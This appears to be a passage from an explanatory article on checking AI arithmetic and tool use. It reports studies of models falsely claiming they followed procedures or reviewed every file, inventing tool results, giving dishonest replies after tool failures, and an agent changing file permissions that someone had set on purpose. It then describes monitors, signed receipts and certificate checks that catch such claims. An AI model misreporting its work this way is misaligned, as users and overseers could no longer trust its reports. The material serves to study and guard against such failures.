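Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The overlap is probably smaller for arithmetic, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options.

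Repeated answers from one model have a similar weakness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model wrong less often but concentrates the errors that remain, so its answers are more likely to agree on a wrong one. The paper tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, and none improved on a plain count. According to *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), agreement stops being a useful measure of confidence when a model repeats one wrong answer.

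Whether asking the model twice reveals an arithmetic error seems to depend on the kind of error. A slip in the middle of a long sum probably won't recur in the same place, so two different answers are a useful warning. But if the model misreads a delivery charge as 394.95 because the invoice is blurred, it may well make the same mistake again. Mohsenvand ran each model only once per problem, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the errors would have recurred.

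### Claims to have followed the procedure

A user who wants the formula to run exactly as written might tell the model to follow it step by step, and then ask whether it did. Halstead and Westover tried this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, both from 2024. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The models received a short program that factors a number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors. Their instructions were to carry out the program exactly, without shortcuts, and then determine whether they had skipped anything. The number was 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407, so running the program in full requires trying 1,860 divisors. Three of the five versions of the prompt wrongly implied that the number was prime.

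Across the five versions, the counts in their table add up as follows:

| Model | Admitted not following the program | Falsely claimed to have followed it | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 60 | 61 | 30 | 151 |
| o1 | 3 | 123 | 24 | 150 |

"Neither" includes attempts that failed because of a rate limit. By these counts, o1-preview made the false claim in 40% of trials and o1 in 82%. The text of the same post gives 6.7% and 27%, which would fit 2 and 8 trials out of 30. The table lists 3 and 9 for the first version of the prompt, so the percentages in the text may come from an earlier count of that version alone. In both sets of figures, o1 made the false claim more often.

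Halstead and Westover suspect that training caused the difference. In one stage of OpenAI's training, a second model scored the answers without seeing the reasoning. A model that had taken a shortcut could therefore get a better score by denying it. OpenAI used this stage for o1 but not for o1-preview, which fits the explanation, though other differences in training could also have contributed. They also consider whether a demand to try thousands of divisors by hand is so absurd that a model treats it as a request to pretend.

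Models released since then still depart from procedures they are given. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, where each step combines two earlier values. On average, the first answer was right 63% of the time for 5-step procedures and 20% of the time for 95-step ones. Very large numbers explain part of the drop, but accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100. The models did much better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Panda and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which would probably score higher.

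The check of individual steps bears directly on the run claim. Ten of the models usually showed their steps, and seven of these reached a correct final answer despite a wrong step on 12–20% of the problems. A complete-looking list of steps was also poor evidence, since only 36.9% of replies with the right number of steps had every step right. As the procedures grew longer, a larger share of the first errors were skipped steps and mixed-up operands rather than bad arithmetic.

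More recent evidence on false claims comes from tests of file reading rather than arithmetic. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to open files one at a time. With the default wording, none complied in 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction in all ten of its sessions and then bypassed it each time. Nine people who read only the models' replies identified none of the 15 replies in which a model had complied.

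Models newer than o1 also make false claims about their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of documents or code. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the model explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 80.4% it either made that claim or didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require long and thorough reading, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would misreport a three-term sum.

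Both teams could detect the false claims because the software around the model had recorded which files it opened. A model doing arithmetic unaided leaves no such record. In the factoring test, an answer that called the number prime exposed a false claim, because a faithful run finds the factors. But when the answer is right, the user can rely only on the model's written working and its assurance.

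### When unaided arithmetic is acceptable

A model's unaided arithmetic is acceptable when the numbers are short, the operations are few, and a wrong answer would do little harm or be easy to catch. A buyer who wants a rough invoice total can ask any leading model. A clerk can do the same if accounting software will recompute the total anyway, because the assurance then comes from the software.

Asking the model to do the arithmetic itself makes less sense for thousands of invoices. Even at an error rate of one in ten thousand, a firm that processes 100,000 invoices should expect about ten wrong totals, and it would have to recompute all of them to find the ten. A program that can recompute the totals could have done the arithmetic from the start. Unaided arithmetic is also the wrong choice when someone needs evidence that the formula ran.

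Some failures are easy to see, such as a reply that breaks off or working that skips a line. Others appear when two attempts disagree. The worst are wrong answers that look complete and plausible. If a model returns 1,510.05 for the invoice instead of 1,500.05, the total has the right number of digits, roughly the right size and the right last digit, and a user will find the error only by doing the sum again.

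## Running the formula in code and reporting the result

A tool call removes nearly all arithmetic errors from an invoice total, because a program does the sum instead of the model. But the model still has to pass the numbers to the program and report the result, and most of the remaining errors happen in those two steps.

The approach dates from November 2022, when Gao, Madaan and colleagues published *PAL* (program-aided language models). They had a model write its solution to a word problem as a short Python program, which the computer then ran to get the answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues published almost the same idea within days as *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained a model to choose when to call a tool. It could write `Calculator(400 / 1400)` mid-sentence, receive 0.29 and continue writing.

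Developers now usually give the model each tool's name, description and list of parameters in advance. Many systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can also run code partway through it, as OpenAI described in its April 2025 documentation for o3 and o4-mini.

For the invoice, the whole process could look like this:

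1. The model writes a call: `calculate("A + B - C", A="1250.00", B="349.95", C="99.90")`.
2. The runtime parses the formula, substitutes the values and computes the total in whole cents.
3. The runtime returns the output to the model: `{"status": "ok", "total": "1500.05"}`.
4. The model writes its reply: "The total before VAT is €1,500.05."

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write the same process as three equations:

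(τ, c) = M_call(q, s, T)

z = τ(c)

y = M_resp(q, s, c, z)

The model M receives a question q, the developer's instructions s and a set of tools T. It picks a tool τ and writes a call c. The tool returns the payload z, and the model uses it to write the reply y. Only the step from c to z is ordinary software. The model produces both c and y by predicting tokens, so even a perfect calculator doesn't guarantee that the call was right or that the reply repeats the result.

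### A calculator or free-form Python

The runtime can offer the model a calculator with a few operations, or let it write any Python program. A restricted calculator turns the formula into a tree. For A + B − C, the top of the tree is a subtraction, with A + B on one side and C on the other. The calculator then rejects anything that isn't a name, a number, a bracket or a permitted operation. The calculator can't open a file or contact a server, and a user can read the formula at a glance. Passing the model's text straight to Python's `eval` gives no such protection, because `eval` runs any Python expression, including one that deletes files.

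*OccamLLM* (2024), by Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, restricts the model even further by having it write no code, so an attacker has no generated code to exploit. The model's internal activity instead controls a small symbolic network that picks an operation from a fixed set, such as addition, division or square root, and computes the result exactly in a single step. The version built on Llama 3 got every single-operation test right. But A + B − C needs two operations, and a trained network still chooses them and could add the discount instead of subtracting it.

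Coverage is the argument for Python. A four-function calculator can't count the days between two dates, and it can't find an annual percentage rate, which generally means trying rates until the loan's payments balance. Python can do both, but it adds the language, its libraries and the sandbox to the trusted base. (A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.)

A list of permitted commands is a weak substitute for a good sandbox. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave AI agents a safe calculator and a shell limited to 24 commands and 30 seconds per command. One of those commands was `python3`, which can do most of what the missing commands do. The researchers also normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction on 24 tasks with an unreadable file or similar fault, correct answers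 by the reasoning model DeepSeek-V4 rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing permissions helped in the test, but it could also let an agent remove a restriction that someone had set on purpose.

Free-form code also makes it harder to check the claim that the formula was run. The program `print(1500.05)` runs without errors and gives the right total for the invoice, but it never adds or subtracts anything. A log would show that Python ran, but someone would have to read the program to see that it didn't compute the formula. With a restricted calculator, the runtime can compare the submitted formula with the one the user approved. It therefore makes sense to use the calculator for invoices and Python only for formulas that need it, preferably in programs people have already reviewed.

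### When the model makes no call

A model with access to a calculator can still answer without using it, or claim to have used a tool it doesn't have. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported an example in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model had no coding tool in these tests, but in 71 conversations it claimed that it could run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copy the numbers into its answer. The model is long out of date, but later tests found related behavior in other models.

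Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 logged runs by 13 models using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In one set of up to 200 runs per model, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported a tool result without running a tool in 38.5% of its runs, and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B in 42.5%. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never did. These rates are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged. The models tested are well behind current ones.

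Much of the problem came from the test harness, the software that passed text between the models and the tools. A model was supposed to write an action, such as a weather lookup, wait for the result, and then write a line beginning "Final Answer". If it wrote both at once, guessing the result, the harness accepted the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model replied without any tool result.

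The same model can behave quite differently with a different interface. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A developer can therefore prevent many invented results by making the model stop writing after each call, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an action the harness has not run.

Invented results can also look like success. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of its ordinary runs that Gurram could check. It still scored 63.4% on a simple comparison of its answers with reference texts, because the answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the tool calls, their arguments and the reported values, the score fell to 5.6%.

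Warning a model not to invent numbers helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that it won't. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three models for 240 quantities that only a specialized tool could supply. Without tools or a warning, the models invented 97.1% to 100% of them. With a warning, two models invented none and the smallest model invented five. Zero out of 240 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.58%.

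When Ali and colleagues gave the models the tools, none of them invented anything. But the two larger models obtained only 81% and 84% of the quantities through a tool call, and the smallest obtained 27%. A system can avoid false totals by leaving totals out, so a developer has to measure how often it obtains a number through a tool call as well as how often it invents one. For a task as simple as the invoice, the runtime can also require a calculator call before it accepts any total, much as Sethi and colleagues forced a tool call on the first turn of their tests.

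### When the call has the wrong arguments

A calculator accepts any valid amount, so if the model enters the misread delivery charge of 394.95, it returns 1,545.05 with no error.

Gurram measured how much damage one such argument does by comparing pairs of runs in which the same model did the same task. In one run of each pair, the harness replaced an argument in the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The model saw the result of the altered call and could make the call again correctly if it noticed the problem.

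| | Pairs | Wrong without the change | Wrong with the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, seven models | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points |
| Altered runs whose calls all passed validation | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points |

The overall increase is smaller because in many runs the model never made a working call, so there was nothing to corrupt. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 failed because the model never repeated the call with the correct argument. The harness changed the argument after the model had written it, so the test shows how rarely these models recover from a wrong argument, not how often they write one.

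Judging the answers by their text would have hidden most of the effect. A panel of three language models, which compared answers with descriptions of the tasks, put the increase at only 2.5 points. A simple text match even showed a small improvement, because an answer about the wrong city still shared words with the reference.

A better safeguard is to compare the arguments with the request before the tool runs. If the invoice is available as structured data, the runtime can fetch A, B and C by name, so the model doesn't have to write out the digits. Gurram suggests checks of this kind but has no independent test of how well they work.

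### When the tool fails

A calculator can also return nothing useful even when the model calls it correctly. The model's response then seems to depend largely on whether the calculator's output is labelled as an error.

Sethi and colleagues tested this with 1,024 items in 16 fictional settings, such as banking and stock control. In every item, the model had to call a tool, which returned an unusable result. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they repeated part of the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They calculated the main rates from the 688 items in which the tool was supposed to provide the requested value.

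A reply counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the payload couldn't support, or if it withheld the value for an invented reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. With instructions like those a business might use, 14.10% of the main model's replies were dishonest. The rate varied greatly with the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
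| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The 45.3% probably overstates the danger, because repeating unusable content as the answer also counted as dishonest. Few people would be fooled by a reply that their balance is "[REDACTED]", but an outdated balance is much harder to spot.

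Instructions had a large effect. The businesslike instructions told the model to base its answer on the tool's output. Without that clause, the dishonest share was lower, at 10.17%. The other three models also invented values more often with the clause, by 6 to 17 percentage points. A model that must answer from the tool's output has no obvious way to respond when that output is useless.

Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the model to write a status line before answering, marking the retrieval as OK, or as FAILED if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. The dishonest share fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Software can also read the status line and hold back any number that follows a FAILED.

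However, the test doesn't show how many good results the instruction suppresses. Every payload was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. To measure the suppression, a developer would need to run the same instruction on working calls.

For a calculator, the runtime can do most of this checking without the model's cooperation. It can confirm that the output is a number with two decimals and within the permitted range, and return an error if it isn't. Sethi and colleagues list converting silent failures into labelled ones in this way as future work, but their results suggest it would help.

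### When some of the data is missing

Incomplete data is a harder problem because the output can still be a plausible number. Suppose the invoice's goods total is the sum of five lines of €250.00, and the program that reads them returns only three. A becomes 750.00, and the calculator correctly returns a total of 1,000.05.

Kaynar and colleagues produced failures like this when they tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks with real files, databases and web requests. Across 2,100 runs with a planted fault, the models reached the correct answer in 19% to 68% of cases and confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 6% to 26%. Partial data was the worst fault, leading to such answers in 38.3% of the runs that had it. In one case, an agent reported total revenue of 32,000.00 instead of 48,750 because it had added up only half of the rows.

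The models usually accepted such data. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values lowered the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. Such an instruction can only help if the model detects that something is missing. Written reasoning seems to make this more likely, since the overall rate of false answers rose to 25.6% without it.

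Kaynar and colleagues found that 15.3% of runs still ended in a false answer after an explicit refusal of access to a file, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no false answers after an error message. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In the test by Sethi and colleagues, no other source had the value, so the model could only report the failure or make something up. Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents other ways to reach an answer and also counted mistakes made that way as false answers.

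They also added a monitor. Its code checked whether the main values in an answer appeared in any tool output, and recomputed simple sums and averages from the retrieved rows. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked for other problems, such as an agent straying from the question. Together, the code checks and the second model raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version only asked the language model whether an answer was invented, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 times versus 46).

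On partial data, the full monitor reduced false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone didn't reduce them at all. A total computed from three rows agrees with those rows even if others are missing. To catch the error, a checker needs outside information about what the data should contain. Many invoices state a goods total, and a database can return the number of rows along with the rows. If the goods total is 1,250.00 and the lines add up to 750.00, the runtime should stop before it computes anything else.

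### Signed receipts for tool calls

The model can report the wrong number even after a correct calculation. Gurram's results give a rough idea of how often this happens. DeepSeek-V3 made the right calls with the right arguments in 73.9% of ordinary runs, but only 69.3% of runs were fully correct. In the remaining 4.6% of runs, the calls were right but the reply had wrong or missing values or, in tasks such as booking an appointment, the final state was wrong.

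A signed receipt gives the runtime something reliable to compare the reply with. In the system described by Basu, the runtime makes one for every tool call. For the invoice, it could contain:

- an identifier, such as R17
- the name of the tool, `calculate`
- a hash of the inputs
- a hash of the output
- the number of results, which is 1
- the main facts in the output, here a total of 1500.05
- the time of the call and how long it took
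- a signature

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing even one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Basu computes the signature from several of the fields and a secret key:

signature = HMAC(id, tool, input hash, output hash, time; key)

HMAC is a standard method for computing such a code. Only the runtime has the key, so the model can write something that looks like a receipt but can't produce a valid code for it.

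After the call, the model receives the output and the receipt's identifier, R17. It writes its reply and tags each factual claim with the receipt that supports it. A separate program looks up R17, checks the signature and compares the number in the reply with the one in the receipt. If the model writes 1,510.05, the numbers don't match. If it cites a receipt R18 but never called the calculator, the program finds no such receipt.

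Basu tested the system on 1,800 replies, of which 1,200 had a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 89.1% of altered facts and 87.6% of wrong counts, and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies. The check took about 12 milliseconds.

Checking for a receipt should in principle catch every invented call. The paper doesn't explain why 5.8% were missed, but the weak point is probably the link between the text and the receipts. Models followed the tagging instructions only 85% to 92% of the time, and the system treated untagged replies as unsupported. The errors were artificial, so the rates may differ for mistakes that models make on their own.

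The signature as printed also has a gap, because it leaves out the result count and the list of facts, although the text describes the count as protected. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the total in R17 to 1,510.05 without invalidating the signature. The hash of the output would expose the change only if the checker recomputed the hash from the original output, so signing every field is simpler.

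HMAC uses the same key to make and check a signature, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable within one company, but it won't convince a customer. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) instead uses public-key signatures, which are made with a private key and which anyone can check with the public key. The signing program runs separately from the agent, between it and the tools. It records whether each call succeeded, failed or never ran, so that a failed call can't support a claim of success. The agent must have no other way to reach the tools, such as its own shell, or some calls will leave no receipt.

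In Maxwell's tests, signature checks detected all 200 altered receipts. Comparing receipts with ordinary prose was harder. On 250 prepared examples, the system judged 93.2% of replies correctly. On 60 replies from live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies. Some false alarms came from unfamiliar tool names, and others from replies that accurately reported a failed attempt. A total in a fixed field should be much easier to compare with a receipt than a sentence about what an agent did.

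These receipts have no standard format yet. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit. Maxwell's system supports a competing draft, AER-1.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a system that shows users which numbers have been checked, whereas a receipt check can run out of their sight. The display software marks a number only if it matches a structured record from a data source, called a claim. A claim contains an identifier, what the number measures, whom or what it concerns, a date, the value and the unit. The World Bank's project of the same name provides code for the system in TypeScript and Python.

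For the invoice, the calculator would return a claim with the identifier T1, the description "total before VAT", the invoice number, the date, the value 1500.05 and the unit euros. The model wraps the number in its reply in a tag that refers to T1. The display software looks up the claim and compares its value with the tagged number. It marks the number as verified if they match and shows a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark. The display software ignores any tick or "verified" that the model types, so the model can't add the mark itself. A careless reader might still mistake a typed tick for the real mark, so the two should look different.

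What counts as a match depends on a stated policy. With v for the displayed number and v* for the value in the claim, the main options are:

- Exact: v = v*.
- Rounded to d decimals: round(v, d) = round(v*, d).
- Tolerance: v differs from v* by at most a stated amount or percentage, and the text includes a word such as "about".

A further option accepts changes of scale, such as 1.5 thousand for 1,500.

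The exact policy can be too strict for ordinary writing. In Solatorio's example, the data source gave economic growth in the Philippines as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the display software put a warning next to it.

The looser policies can let real errors through. The rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the policy allows rounding to whole euros, the reply can give any total from 1,499.50 to 1,500.49 and still get the mark, since every total in that range rounds to 1,500. It would be safer to round only the value in the claim and require the reply to show exactly 1,500. Amounts to pay should use the exact policy.

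Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a claim under the policy, and that a correctly tagged match always gets it. The paper doesn't measure how often models use the tags correctly, and it leaves calculated values, such as sums and ratios, for future work. If the data source supplies only A, B and C as claims and the model works out the total, the total has no claim to match, so the calculator has to return its result as a claim.

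Another way to prevent copying errors is to have the model write a placeholder, such as {total}, which the display software replaces with the value, such as 1,500.05. The model then can't swap two digits, though it might still choose the wrong placeholder.

### The invoice under both checks

The table is for a setup in which the calculator stores its result in a receipt and in a claim, the model tags its numbers, and both checks compare amounts to the cent.

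| What happens | Receipt check | Proof-Carrying Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses 1,500.05 without a call | No receipt | Not verified |
| The calculator returns 1,500.05 and the reply gives 1,510.05 | Mismatch | Warning |
| The model submits A + B + C and reports 1,699.85 | Passes | Verified |
| The model enters delivery as 394.95 and reports 1,545.05 | Passes | Verified |
| The model runs `print(1500.05)` and reports the output | Passes | Verified |
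| The user asks about May, and the model cites April's invoice for the same amount | Passes | Verified |

In the third row, the receipt is genuine because the runtime did compute A + B + C, and the reply repeats the result faithfully. But the user wanted the discount subtracted, and neither check tests whether the formula is right. In the last row, the date is wrong, but the number is right by coincidence because the supplier charges the same amount every month. The mistake will cost money only when the price changes. A user who opens the details of the verified number could notice the wrong date, but the mark gives them no reason to look.

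The runtime can catch the wrong formula and the misread amount by checking the call as well as the result. Once the user has approved A + B − C with its three values, the runtime can hash that call and compare that hash with the input hash in the receipt. Both calls have to be in the same standard form, since an extra space or trailing zero would change the hash. The comparison rejects `print(1500.05)` because the user never approved that program. If the approved call includes the invoice number and date, the comparison also catches the mix-up between April and May.

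All of this depends on trusting the company that runs the system, because it holds the signing key and could sign a receipt for a calculation that never took place. When recomputing isn't an option, a cryptographic proof of the run can replace that trust.

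## Answers that carry their own check

A signed receipt helps only a user who trusts the company that signed it. Some answers don't require that trust, because anyone who has the question can check them, often with much less work than it took to find them. The oldest checks of this kind use remainders.

In cents, the invoice is 125,000 + 34,995 − 9,990 = 150,005. This total passes the check of casting out nines, since both sides leave a remainder of 2 when divided by nine. But 105,005 also passes, although the 5 and the 0 next to it are swapped, an error that would cost the seller €450. Dividing by 11 reveals the error. The three amounts leave remainders of 7, 4 and 2, so the total should leave 7 + 4 − 2 = 9. The correct total leaves 9, but 105,005 leaves 10.

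A check with 11 catches every swap of two different neighboring digits. Such a swap changes the number by 9 times the difference between the digits, times a power of 10, and 11 never divides that. But swapping digits two places apart changes the number by a multiple of 99, so 100,505 passes both checks.

### A random prime

Any fixed list of divisors leaves gaps like this, and a dishonest producer can look for them. The checker can prevent this by picking the divisor at random after receiving the answer.

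Let D be the difference between the reported total and the correct one. A wrong total passes only if the divisor divides D. This is unlikely for a random prime, because a number has few different prime factors. Each is at least 2, so k of them multiply to at least 2^k, and D can have at most log₂|D| of them. If the checker picks one of M primes with equal probability, then for any wrong total

Pr[wrong total passes] ≤ log₂|D| / M

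Using only large primes improves the bound. There are 68,906 six-digit primes, and the product of any two is more than 10 billion. If the error is below 10 billion cents (€100 million), at most one of these primes divides it, so a wrong total passes with probability at most 1 in 68,906.

Checking a product by its remainders saves no work on an invoice, but it does on long multiplications. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million one-digit multiplications. The checker only has to find the remainders of the two numbers and their product modulo a randomly chosen prime, each at most six digits long, then multiply the first two and check that the result matches the third modulo that prime. A wrong product passes with probability below 0.6%, or about 1 in 30,000 with two independently chosen primes. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010)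 traces such checks back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra.

Two people can also use remainders to check whether their copies of a file match. Törn's *Probabilistic Algorithms* treats a file of 2^32 bits, about half a gigabyte, as one large number and takes its remainder modulo a random prime below 2^70. Two different files have the same remainder with probability below 2^−32, or about one in four billion, so the two people need to exchange only a few dozen characters.

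### Program checkers

A remainder check looks at one answer. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of checkers that can also ask the program about other inputs. As McConnell and colleagues summarize the definition, a checker for a program P that should compute a function f behaves as follows on an input x:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability.
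- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.
- If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either.

One of their checkers is for programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers that networks G and H are different, the checker picks one of them at random, scrambles its labels, and runs the program on the result and G. A correct program answers "same" if the checker picked G and "different" if it picked H. But if G and H are the same, the scrambled network doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer matches the choice only half the time. A wrong answer passes 20 rounds of this test with a probability of about one in a million.

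Follow-up work showed how to get right answers from a program that is usually, but not always, right. Suppose a calculator adds most pairs of numbers correctly but fails on 125,000 + 34,995. The user can pick a random number, say 48,213, and ask for 125,000 + 48,213 and 34,995 − 48,213 instead. The results, 173,213 and −13,218, add up to 159,995, the correct answer. This works if the errors are scattered, but not if the calculator gets every sum involving 125,000 wrong.

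### Certifying algorithms

Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote *Certifying Algorithms*, came to the subject through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing of a network in which no links crossed, although LEDA had reported that no such drawing was possible. They took days to find the mistake, and they concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its users can easily check.

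LEDA's later version returns a certificate with either answer. If the network can be drawn without crossings, the certificate describes a layout. Otherwise, it identifies a part of the network that has one of two forbidden shapes: five points all linked to each other, or three points each linked to the same three others. The links may pass through further points. The program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130.

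McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it returns, with each answer y to an input x, a certificate w that is easy to check against x and y. It must also be easy to prove that a valid w implies y is correct. The user doesn't need to know why a certificate always exists, which can be much harder to prove. In the drawing example, the certificate's existence is a theorem from the early 20th century, while the proof that the forbidden shapes can't be drawn without crossings takes a few lines.

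These conditions are stricter than Blum and Kannan's, which allow a complicated checker as long as it runs in a reasonable time. A complicated checker may contain as many bugs as the program it checks. Simple checkers can have bugs too, and a mistake later turned up in LEDA's one-page matching checker.

A checker also has to test the whole specification. If it tested only whether a sorting program's output is in order, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass, so the checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. It should use its own copy of the input, in case the program has changed the original.

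A program that reports gcd(212, 159) = 53 can supply the coefficients 1 and −1 as its certificate. The user confirms that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53) and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53, which rules out a larger common divisor. If the program had reported 1, which also divides both numbers, it could not have supplied a valid certificate, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 and so none equals 1.

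Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor by repeated division. An extended version also finds the two coefficients, with little extra work, by tracking how each remainder combines the two inputs. For 212 and 159, the algorithm needs only two divisions, so the user could rerun it as easily as check the answer. For two 1,000-digit numbers, it needs nearly 2,000 divisions on average, while the check still takes two divisions, two multiplications and an addition.

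Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, has certificates based on a principle called duality. Suppose a baker earns €3 on a loaf and €4 on a cake. Each takes an hour of oven time, a loaf takes 1 kg of flour and a cake 2 kg, and the baker has 10 hours and 14 kg. A program reports that the best plan is 6 loaves and 4 cakes, which earns €34. The certificate is the pair of multipliers 2 and 1. For x loaves and y cakes, twice the oven limit plus the flour limit gives

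2(x + y) + (x + 2y) = 3x + 4y ≤ 2 × 10 + 14 = 34

The middle expression is the baker's profit, so no plan can earn more than €34. McConnell and colleagues point out that commercial solvers use floating point, so rounding can make their answers wrong. They describe a method that uses fast floating point to find the plan and exact fractions to check it. In one of their examples, an old version of the software Mathematica returned 2 as the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, an error that even a simple check would have caught.

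### Freivalds' test

Some answers can be checked with little computation and no certificate. In the late 1970s, Freivalds published such a test for the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Lecture notes from the University of Washington's *CSE525* describe the test as one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms.

Suppose two customers each want two products, and two suppliers sell both. Table A has a row for each customer's order, and table B has a column for each supplier's prices. With a semicolon between rows:

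A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [5 6; 7 8]

AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The product AB contains every customer's bill from every supplier. For example, the first customer would pay the first supplier 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Suppose an AI system reports C = [19 22; 43 51], where the last entry should be 50.

The test tosses a coin for each supplier and writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails, which gives a random vector r. It adds up the prices of the suppliers that came up heads (Br) and computes each customer's bill at those combined prices, A(Br). It then compares these bills with the sums of the reported ones, Cr. There are four equally likely outcomes:

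| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

The test misses this error half the time, and it misses no error more often than that. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row and some column j. The test can miss the error only if the entries of that row, each multiplied by its coin, add up to zero. Suppose we toss coin j last, and the other coins give a sum of s. The final sum is s if coin j is 0 and s + d if it is 1. Since d isn't zero, at most one of these sums is zero, so the test misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

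Each further round uses new coin flips and at least halves the chance of a miss, so 20 rounds bring it below one in a million. Alternatively, the checker can pick each entry of r from a million values instead of two. At most one of those values leads to a miss, so one round is enough.

For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test takes about a million multiplications and a few million additions. The test needs exact arithmetic, because floating-point rounding alone can make a correct product fail. It also depends on randomness. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) calls it a longstanding challenge to reduce that dependence while still checking faster than multiplying. The paper's methods work when few entries of C are wrong.

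### Self-Proving models

The certificates described so far came from ordinary programs. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to produce them instead. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

A Self-Proving model answers a question x with y and must then prove to a verifier V that y is correct. V is an ordinary program that people have written and analyzed, and it may send the model several rounds of queries before accepting or rejecting. V must be complete and sound in the strict cryptographic sense. Completeness means that an honest prover can always get V to accept the correct answer. Soundness means that, for every x, V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, however powerful the prover.

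Amit and colleagues then define a model's verifiability as its average success:

verifiability = Pr[V accepts y after questioning the model]

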